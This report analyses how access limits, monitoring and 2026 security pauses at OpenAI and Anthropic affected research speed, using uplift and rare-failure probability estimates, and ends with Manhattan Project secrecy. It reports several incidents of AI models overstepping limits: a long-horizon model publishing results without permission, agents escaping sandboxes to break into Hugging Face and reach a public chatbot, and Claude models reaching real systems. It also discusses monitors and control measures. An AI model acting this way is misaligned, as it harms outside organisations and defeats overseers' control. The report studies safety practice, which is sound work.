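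1 − (2.5/4)^0.19 ≈ 8%

of the company's progress.

The result depends on what "roughly ten times" means. The loss would be about 10% if doubling progress took only five times the reported uplift, and about 7% if it took twenty times.

The formula itself could also be wrong. An alternative, as in the earlier example, is to assume that researchers spend part of their time waiting for computers and that AI cannot shorten this wait. For a fortyfold uplift to double progress, waiting must make up about 49% of research time without AI, and the loss is then 11%. The table applies both methods to different assumptions about the old model.

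| Uplift without Mythos Preview | Task output lost | Progress lost, fixed elasticity | Progress lost, fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI at all) | 75% | 23% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 37.5% | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| 3.5 | 12.5% | 2% | 3% |

Comparing Mythos Preview with no AI, rather than with the old model, would roughly triple the estimated loss of progress. The old model's uplift, which Anthropic has not published, is therefore the most important number missing from the estimate.

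Outside testers gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them and Opus 4.6 two. The testers estimated, from a simplified version of the task, that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to develop and test what Mythos Preview had found. However, this was a single well-defined task on which progress was easy to check, unlike much AI research. Anthropic also tested how much each model could speed up the training of a small language model, and recorded average speedups of about 61 times for Mythos Preview and 31 times for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was clearly better on both tests, but neither measured how much more a researcher produces by using it.

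If the 8% estimate is right, withholding the model from staff for the six weeks before its limited release would have set progress back by about two and a half working days out of 30. The 24-hour review would have set it back by about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day, assuming staff would have got full value from the model immediately.

These figures assume that the whole company loses the model. The company might then use the chips that would have run it for experiments, which would offset some of the loss. If only a few researchers lose access, the company's overall progress barely changes, but those researchers' output still falls by 37.5%.

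### Why safety work may be different

The estimate of e describes Anthropic's progress in general and may not hold for alignment and evaluation teams. A team that spends most of its time reading transcripts and designing tests may depend less on large training runs, so its progress would follow its researchers' output more closely. With an e of 0.6, chosen only for illustration, losing Mythos Preview would reduce the team's progress by about 25%. If progress were proportional to output, the loss would be the full 37.5%. Interpretability researchers who need many chips to process a model's activations might have an e much closer to 0.19.

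The uplift may also differ. In Anthropic's examples of typical staff use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an interpretability researcher had the model build software for an experiment, run it and report the results, and a safeguards engineer had it translate safety-test prompts into six languages. Safety staff benefit from help with such engineering, but the model may help them less in deciding what an odd result means, since Anthropic found less acceleration in research judgement.

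Safety researchers also have a particular reason to check the model's work. The risk update discusses the possibility that a misaligned model could deliberately do poor work on safety research or undermine it. Anthropic rates the overall risk as very low, but researchers who take the possibility seriously have to check the model's results more carefully, which reduces what they gain from using it.

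This arithmetic does not apply when the unreleased model is itself the subject of the research. An engineer without Mythos Preview can write the same program more slowly with Opus 4.6, but an evaluator studying how Mythos Preview behaves in long working sessions cannot substitute Opus 4.6, and cannot continue without access to the new model or its transcripts.

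## OpenAI's long-horizon model: access paused, then restored to a limited group

Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview by letting many of its staff use it. OpenAI allowed only limited use of an unreleased model in 2026 and still found failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, then restored access for a limited group. The case suggests that narrow access can reveal new problems, but OpenAI has published too little to show how narrow the access was or how much research the pause delayed.

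### The model and its proof

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model showed how to build ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero.

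OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. The proof came from testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a simplified version that they had checked themselves. They write that the model generated the original mathematics in one shot and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

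Some of the research that followed needed only the written proof. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, found a simpler argument after reading it, and later showed that δ can be as large as 0.014. Other follow-up work required the model itself. For example, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. A pause in access would stop only the work that requires the model.

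### The pause and the return

OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and staff began to use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes several incidents in which the model, to finish a task, exceeded the limits people had set. In one, it published results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused internal use.

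OpenAI then turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions in long sessions, so it also trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews each session as a whole, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

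Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Limited access resumed several weeks before the July post, and OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. The replay is modest evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI gives no counts and safeguards built in response to certain incidents should do better on those than on new ones.

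OpenAI does not say who could use the model at any stage, but it must have kept running the model during the pause, because it trained it further and replayed tasks on it. At least some alignment and evaluation staff presumably kept their access while other users lost theirs. This is the opposite of the fear that safety teams lose the most from access restrictions, although an alignment researcher with an unrelated project may also have had to stop.

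### What limited use was enough to find

The case is good evidence that a company can learn something new about a model without giving it to its whole staff. OpenAI could also rerun the failures as tests after the original sessions ended, so a small group can supply material that evaluators use for months.

OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with revealing the failures, but the monitoring exposed them, while the limits mainly reduced the possible damage. "Limited" could mean few people, few tasks or both. At least one incident arose in an internal evaluation rather than in everyday staff work, when the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI could have found this failure without any ordinary users, as long as it gave the model a long, realistic task.

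The July post does not give the number of users or sessions, or address whether a larger group would have found the failures sooner. Probability theory partly answers that question.

### How many sessions reveal a rare failure

The formula applied earlier to Mythos Preview also applies here. If a failure has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 sessions and 95% with 3,000.

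Those sessions accumulate faster if the first access group is larger. The table is based on the assumptions that each person runs two sessions per working day and that monitoring catches every failure.

| Users | Sessions in 10 working days | Chance of finding the failure in that time | Working days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 18% | 150 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 63% | 30 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 98% | 7.5 |
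| 1,000 | 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 |

A group of 10 would probably miss this failure during a trial of a few weeks. More users would find it sooner, but the model would also do more damage before anyone could react. If a company needs two working days to understand a failure and stop access, 50 people would run another 200 sessions in that time, with 0.2 further failures on average, and a thousand people would run another 4,000, with four further failures. Wide access is the better choice when a failure only wastes an afternoon, but a company has good reason to keep the group small and accept slower discovery when a failure could damage another organisation's systems.

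It could also start with a few users and add more as sessions without a failure accumulate. By the same formula, 300 such sessions make a failure rate above roughly 1% unlikely, and 3,000 make a rate above roughly 1 in 1,000 unlikely. OpenAI's report of several weeks without serious circumvention would be much more informative if it included the number of sessions in those weeks.

### Finding some failures without finding most

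OpenAI's limited use revealed several failures, which may seem to conflict with the 10% figure. But a new model can fail in many ways. Suppose that there are 20 different failures, each occurring independently in 1 of 1,000 sessions. The chance that 100 sessions reveal at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^(20 × 100) ≈ 86%.

On average, however, those sessions reveal only about two of the 20. A small group can be very likely to find something new and still miss most of the problems, so the discoveries at OpenAI do not show that its group was large enough.

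Sessions also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated for each query the probability that it would produce a given harmful behaviour, and found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries causes the behaviour is

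1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every task carries the same small risk, or that 1% of tasks cause the failure a tenth of the time and the rest never do. In the second case, a group that never does the risky tasks will not find the failure, however many sessions it runs. Twenty people from different teams may then be more useful than 100 from one team. Session length also matters, because a model that loses track of its instructions after many hours may behave well in any number of short trials.

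Repeating a task known to be risky is much more efficient than waiting for it to come up. If the task causes the failure a tenth of the time, 30 repetitions have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% chance of producing the failure at least once. Similar confidence would take about 3,000 ordinary sessions. OpenAI's incident-based evaluations can use this approach, but someone first has to discover which tasks are risky.

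Jones and colleagues also offer a way to learn more from a small sample. They measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added queries, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A company could use such forecasts to decide whether to widen access. However, the method assumes that later use resembles the test, and the misuse experiments used short questions about dangerous substances. Sessions that last for days would cost far more to repeat, and nobody has shown that the forecasts would be as accurate for them.

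### Why monitored sessions count for more

The company can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures, while users without a monitor notice 5%, because few people read hours of a model's actions. If failures occur in 1 in 1,000 sessions, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 sessions is 93% with monitoring and 14% without it. Reaching 95% without a monitor would take about 60,000 sessions.

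On these invented figures, one monitored session provides as much information as 18 unmonitored ones, so a company would learn as much from 50 monitored users as from 900 unmonitored users. Monitoring can therefore make up for much of the information lost by keeping the first group small. By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

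Monitoring also takes up users' time. OpenAI says it made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less without weakening them. It does not say how often the safeguards interrupted users before or after the tuning.

Interruptions waste more time when a model works unattended. If the monitor wrongly pauses a 16-hour overnight session at a random moment and the user returns only at the end, the pause wastes eight hours on average. With false alarms in 30% of sessions, the average loss is 2.4 hours per session, or 15%. Reducing false alarms to 5% of sessions cuts the loss to 2.5%. But if the less sensitive monitor also caught only 60% of failures instead of 90%, the group would need about 5,000 sessions rather than 3,300 for a 95% chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 failure. OpenAI says it avoided this trade-off, but outsiders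 cannot check that without its detection rates.

### What the pause may have cost

OpenAI gives no dates for the pause, but the NanoGPT incident allows a rough estimate of its maximum length. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (14 May 2026) reports a record by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that, according to OpenAI, built on results OpenAI's own model had published without permission. The incident therefore happened by mid-May, and probably not long before, since competitors were improving the record repeatedly in those weeks. If the pause began soon afterwards and ended in late June, it lasted somewhat less than two months. It may have been much shorter, because OpenAI might not have paused access until after later incidents.

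With the uplifts assumed earlier for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, a researcher who had to use an older model for 40 working days would lose 37.5% of that period's output, or 15 days' worth. The loss may have been larger or smaller for users of OpenAI's model.

The NanoGPT contest hints at what those users lost. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents based on two released models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, work on the contest for two weeks. In about 10,000 training runs, the agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods, but they could not make any of their new ideas work. OpenAI's unreleased model, by contrast, developed a new schedule for reducing the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), and several later record-holders credited its submission. The paused model may therefore have been strongest at developing new methods, the released models'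 weakest area. However, this compares one success with another company's experiment, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much computing its model needed.

Researchers who lose access to a strong model may be able to get some of its results from a weaker one, with a more elaborate setup and more computing. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had produced a 22-page draft built around the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. But the team knew before it started that an AI model had solved the problem. Researchers choosing a project during a pause don't know which problems the stronger model could solve, and may give up on one that it would have solved.

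Better evidence may come from outside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research access to selected models, some unreleased, and to records of flagged behaviour and interventions. These records could show how many sessions came before each discovery and how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. But Apollo's task is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, so it may not examine how much the safeguards slow research.

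## The 2026 security pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: which research stopped

OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model affected only that model and its users, but from July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped whole categories of research. That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had also reached real computer systems during outside evaluations.

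Both companies had deliberately run these models without their usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The incidents therefore cast doubt on evaluation, and the new controls applied to teams that test models as well as teams that build them. Neither company has published how many experiments or working hours it lost, but both have published which kinds of work they stopped and some of the dates. That is enough to roughly test the claim that evaluation teams lose the most.

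### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first paused all research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. That would have stopped most tests of programming and hacking ability, along with reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. Researchers could presumably still read existing transcripts, analyse finished runs and plan new ones.

OpenAI then cleared jobs one by one, and some needed changes such as a stronger sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) before they could resume. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that until training runs met the requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

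On 7 August OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, an unreleased model. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. The wording covers more than research, so engineers who used Astra to write code presumably lost access too if their setup did not meet the controls.

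By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the new standard, but a "significant number" of jobs did not and stayed on hold. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to all work with Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to every other cyber-related job. Testing the hacking ability of a much weaker model was therefore subject to the same rules as training Astra. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

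OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

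So the biggest run restarted before some of the small experiments did. The small-scale work that continued in August was meant to assess how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A researcher running a small experiment for any other purpose may have waited longer than the team behind the flagship run. OpenAI does not say whose experiments it held back, but exploratory work would be easy to postpone, since no release depends on it.

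### How much "great cost and delays" tells us

OpenAI's admission of "great cost and delays to frontier research" is the most direct statement either company has made about research speed. OpenAI gave no figure, and the statement is hard to use because it combines engineering work, computing and lost time.

The company had reasons both to understate and to overstate the delays. Investors and customers dislike delays, but the company was also answering critics who doubted that it took the July attack seriously, and large delays would suggest that it was making an effort. The admission is good evidence that people inside the company noticed the delays, but very weak evidence of how large they were.

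OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and published its new review process on 18 November, 120 days later. In that time it paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for two weeks in the summer and for up to 11 days in September, a total of up to 25 days, or about a fifth of the period. This figure applies only to those training runs. The largest run lost more time, and jobs that didn't use a frontier model may have lost none. Losing a fifth of training time also doesn't mean losing a fifth of research, because people could analyse earlier results while the runs were stopped.

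### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, so the people working on it lost time and the rest of the run.

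This pause was wider than the July one in some ways. It explicitly included evaluation, and OpenAI said it was defining tool use "broadly". Employees probably also lost access to these models as coding agents, because OpenAI later described "internal inference" as resuming together with reinforcement learning. They could presumably still use weaker models, since the pause covered only the most capable ones. It is unclear whether pretraining stopped. It could have continued if the words "with tool-use" apply to training as well as to inference, because a model in pretraining learns from stored text without using tools.

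Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Eight of those were working days. OpenAI stopped one run first and the rest later, so most jobs must have lost somewhat less time.

OpenAI stopped everything even though its monitoring had worked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company could have ended that one run and let the others continue. It probably stopped them all because of how it approves research. Its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that turned out to be false, every job behind the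 same network restrictions lost part of its justification, whatever its purpose. Using one safety argument for many jobs saves time, but all of them stop if the argument fails.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. After the July attack, it had left a few internet connections open for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says this testing used a vast amount of computing power. Some of the chips used might otherwise have been idle because of the pause, in which case the testing displaced less research than the amount of computing power suggests.

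OpenAI still trains its frontier models without live internet access, a restriction that outlasted the pause. This may matter little for most research once teams have copied the software and data they need. It matters more for training models to search the web, because a stored copy contains only what someone thought to save. In the September incident, the model began looking for a way around the restrictions after its search tool returned irrelevant results.

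### Staged review and GPT-6.2 Astra

By November, OpenAI had turned its emergency measures into a standing procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model in sandboxed environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI offers it to people outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

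The first of these reviews affects access most, because it determines when most employees get the model. Researchers who train and test the model have it earlier, but under tighter conditions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that once a model enters internal deployment, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An alignment researcher could therefore have the new model for weeks and still be unable to use it as freely as a product engineer will later. This doesn't hinder research on how the model behaves in a sandbox, but researchers who want its help with daily work get most of the benefit only after the review.

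The amount of work lost to such a review depends mainly on its length. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview delayed staff use by a day. If OpenAI's review took three weeks, employees would rely on the previous model for 15 working days. Each would lose between five and six days' work, assuming the 37.5% loss of output estimated earlier for Mythos Preview. OpenAI concedes that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases", which affects customers more than researchers.

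IT之家 describes another part of the system, a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, which could save researchers some work because teams do not have to write and test a shutdown mechanism for every experiment.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It was the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Neither InfoCity nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions a new rule about which employees may use the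 model. A self-improvement rating would be a natural reason for such a rule, since the company's own researchers can do the most with such a model.

Even if OpenAI did restrict Astra, many of its staff might hardly notice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many employees already use GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released on the same day, as their default. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark from the AI company Cognition, Sol scores within half a point of Astra. If an engineer's uplift is 4 with Astra and 3.9 with Sol, losing Astra would reduce the engineer's task output by 1 − 3.9/4, or 2.5%. The gap may be wider on difficult research problems, and OpenAI, which sells both models, reported the benchmark result. Still, having a good second model greatly reduces the output lost to an access limit.

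### Anthropic's spring hardening

Anthropic's largest interruption came before the July incidents. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says it did this because Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its old methods of controlling access.

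This effort included the cut in standing access to model weights, which affected both people's accounts and automated ones. The company does not say how many it removed or how many remain. Closing an unused account does not slow research, but an interpretability researcher who reads weights every week would have to request access repeatedly or move to a tool that serves activations. Removing an automated account can interrupt an experiment without warning if a script depends on it.

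As part of the same effort, the company reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers were away for two to three months, the company redirected a large amount of work, between 25 and 38 person-years, from products rather than research.

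Researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, the teams that protect and monitor models. Anthropic does not say how many, although their moves would matter more for research speed than those of the engineers. Alignment research itself may have gained little, since securing a computing cluster does not help researchers understand why a model misbehaves. But capability teams lost staff to safety work during these months, which is the opposite of what one would expect if safety teams bore most of the burden.

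Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. This was a quality measure, so it does not belong in an estimate of how much access limits slow research. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and its automated reviews flagged more problems than people could resolve. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repair.

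For a researcher who had just finished a new environment, the freeze would have had much the same effect as an access limit, because the environment could not enter a production run for weeks. The two measures also began in the same month, so a comparison of Anthropic's output before and after April would measure the combined effect of both. The freeze may even have saved research time, since better checks make losses like the three days of training discarded in February less likely.

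### Anthropic's evaluation pause

After the incidents came to light, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It has not published exact dates, but on 31 August it described the pause among its changes of the past month, and the outside evaluations had resumed by then. The pause therefore probably lasted several weeks and not much more than a month. Anthropic paused its own cyber evaluations only "briefly".

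The difference makes sense because Anthropic could fix its own test environments directly, by moving the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and adding a classifier (an automated detector) that blocks escape attempts. For the outside tests, it had to ask every organisation that worked with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices.

Anthropic stopped training on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier, so the company's cyber evaluators seem to have returned to work before some of their colleagues in reinforcement learning.

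Evaluations resumed under stricter conditions. Before each one, someone must confirm that the sandbox is sealed. Anthropic wants evaluators to let the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. It also wants them to check that every task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to go outside its limits. These checks would slow small exploratory tests the most, unless evaluators can reuse an environment they have already checked. If the checks take two days, an evaluation that runs for ten working days becomes 20% longer, while a one-day test takes three times as long.

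The new rules can also affect evaluation results. Anthropic's classifier ends a task when the model aggressively probes its surroundings, but cyber evaluations partly measure this kind of persistence, so evaluators who leave out the interrupted runs may underestimate the model. Prompts must now state explicitly what the model may and may not touch, which could make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Evaluation teams might then have to retest older models, and no record of the pause would include that time.

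### Did evaluation teams lose most?

The design of access tiers gives some reason to expect companies to stop cyber evaluations first, and the events of 2026 suggest another. Evaluators often use versions of a model with reduced safeguards, which Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calls "helpful-only". Cyber evaluations reward these models for persistence and inventiveness over thousands of runs, so a company that fears an escape has a strong reason to stop these tests.

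Evaluation teams also had more to change when OpenAI and Anthropic raised their standards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its main training runs, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had ended. An evaluator might therefore have had to rebuild a test environment, while a product engineer whose coding agent already ran under a monitor had little to change.

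The table shows what stopped. The entries for transcripts are an inference, since reading old records does not require anyone to run a model.

| Kind of work | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | Stopped if they used tools, then returned under the strictest rules | Stopped for the most capable models | Outside tests stopped for several weeks, internal ones briefly |
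| Reinforcement learning | Stopped for two weeks on the latest models, longer for the largest run | Stopped for the most capable models | Higher-risk environments stopped for several weeks, some for longer |
| Everyday staff use with tools | Stopped for Astra where controls fell short | Stopped for the most capable models | No pause reported |
| Reading existing transcripts | Could continue | Could continue | Could continue |

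Reinforcement learning appears to have lost at least as much time as evaluation at both companies. Evaluators stopped early but also returned early, because OpenAI moved safety jobs first and Anthropic needed evaluations to check whether its models were safe to train further.

Suppose a company stops 100 jobs on the same day and can move five of them to a secure environment each working day. Twenty of the jobs belong to the evaluation team. If the company moves jobs in random order, the average wait is 10.5 days for every team's jobs. If it moves the evaluation jobs first, they wait 2.5 days on average and the others wait 12.5.

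The research time a team loses is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of its work that stopped. For example, that share might be 90% for the evaluation team, 80% for the reinforcement learning team and 10% for the pretraining team, which rarely lets models use tools.

| Team | Share of work stopped | Days lost, random order | Days lost, evaluation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 90% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
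| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Pretraining | 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The evaluation team loses the most without priority, but with priority it loses less than a quarter as much as the reinforcement learning team. It still loses more than the pretraining team, so priority does not remove its disadvantage altogether. This result assumes that all jobs take equally long to move. Being first in the queue helps much less if an evaluation with a reduced-safeguard model needs a special environment that takes two weeks to build.

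OpenAI promised priority to "safety and alignment workloads", but it did not define the term, report how many of these jobs had moved or say how long they had waited. A test of whether a model can write malicious software might count as safety work and still fall under the strictest controls because it concerns cybersecurity. There is no published order of return for September.

The release dates also slipped, so evaluators who had to wait did not necessarily lose testing time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. If a release is delayed by as long as the evaluators wait, they can still run every test, but the product reaches customers later.

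On this evidence, evaluation teams were the most exposed to a sudden stop, but there is no good evidence that they lost the most research time. The claim is strongest for people who test cyber capabilities, particularly those outside the company, and weakest for alignment researchers who work mainly from transcripts. Those researchers may have lost nothing and even gained, since each incident gave them new material to study.

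### What monitoring costs each team

Monitoring continues after a pause ends, and it affects teams differently. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which need more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also describes the 20% as an addition to the computing used for the monitored work.

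If each team has a fixed computing budget that must also cover its own monitoring, a team that only runs inference can complete about 17% fewer runs (1/1.2 ≈ 83%), because each run now takes 1.2 units of computing instead of 1. A team that uses 30% of its computing for monitored inference and 70% for other work now needs 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.06 units for what used to take 1, so it completes about 6% less.

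In general, if a team spends a share s of its computing on monitored inference, the loss is

1 − 1/(1 + 0.2s).

| Share of computing spent on monitored inference | Reduction in completed work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 100% | 17% |

Evaluators are probably near the bottom of this table, because testing a model mostly means running it. Reinforcement learning teams may not be far above them, since the model has to generate many attempts at a task before training can score them. Pretraining involves little inference and would barely be affected. An evaluation that only asks questions, without tools, may also be unaffected unless another rule covers it.

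The 20% overhead is an average, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads. Cyber evaluations probably have a higher overhead than average, because a model trying to break into a test system will often look suspicious and trigger the compute-intensive investigators. A team that only runs inference would complete 29% fewer runs with a 40% overhead and 9% fewer with a 10% overhead.

The effect of losing these runs depends on what the team is trying to learn. When it is estimating how often a model succeeds at a task, 17% fewer runs makes the margin of error only about 10% wider, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Most evaluators could accept that. The loss matters more when the team is searching for rare failures. If a team could previously afford 3,000 sessions and can now afford 2,500, its chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000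 sessions falls from 95% to 92%. Getting back to 95% requires a budget one-fifth larger. However, the monitor may notice failures that the team would have missed, and this can easily be worth more than the lost sessions.

A company can also choose how to divide the computing overhead of monitoring between its teams. If monitored inference makes up a quarter of all research computing, a 20% overhead on it equals 5% of the total. If the company takes this from a shared pool, every team completes about 5% less work, including the evaluators, who would otherwise lose 17%. The pretraining team would then give up computing for monitors it hardly uses. OpenAI has not said how it divides the overhead, so 17% is what an evaluation team would lose under the least favourable arrangement.

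## Keeping projects secret from colleagues: the Manhattan Project and OpenAI

Compartmentalisation limits what researchers know, whereas the pauses of 2026 stopped them from running models. A researcher may have full use of a model without knowing how a colleague trained it, or that another team has already solved the same problem. A physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, estimated that such secrecy delayed the work by 18 months, which is the best-known claim about its effect on research speed. At OpenAI, some staff have complained of too much internal secrecy and others of too little. Nobody has measured the lost time in either place, although the Manhattan Project left some production figures.

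### Groves's rule and his reasons

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. He wanted each member to understand their own part of the work thoroughly and know nothing more, according to the memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025). Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and the Nuclear Museum writes that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

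His main reason was that an enemy could assemble the secret from pieces that looked harmless, and someone who knew only one piece couldn't give away the rest. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes his fear that stray phrases, names or places might give the project away. In Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), another extract from the memoir, he also wants nothing published that might draw attention to any phase of the work.

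The rule may also have saved some time, since chemists who skipped physics meetings had more time for chemistry. Faster physics would not necessarily have produced a bomb sooner. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components. If the factories making uranium and plutonium were the slowest part of the project, the physicists could have lost weeks without delaying the bomb.

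According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the government's uranium committee came under a policy of strict compartmentalisation in June 1940, more than two years before Groves took charge. The most famous complaint about secrecy is mainly about the years before Groves.

### Szilard's 18 months

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told a Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He explained that scientists had been unable to put "2 and 2" together, according to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. His "best guess", quoted by the Associated Press, was that the bomb could have been ready in about the spring of 1944.

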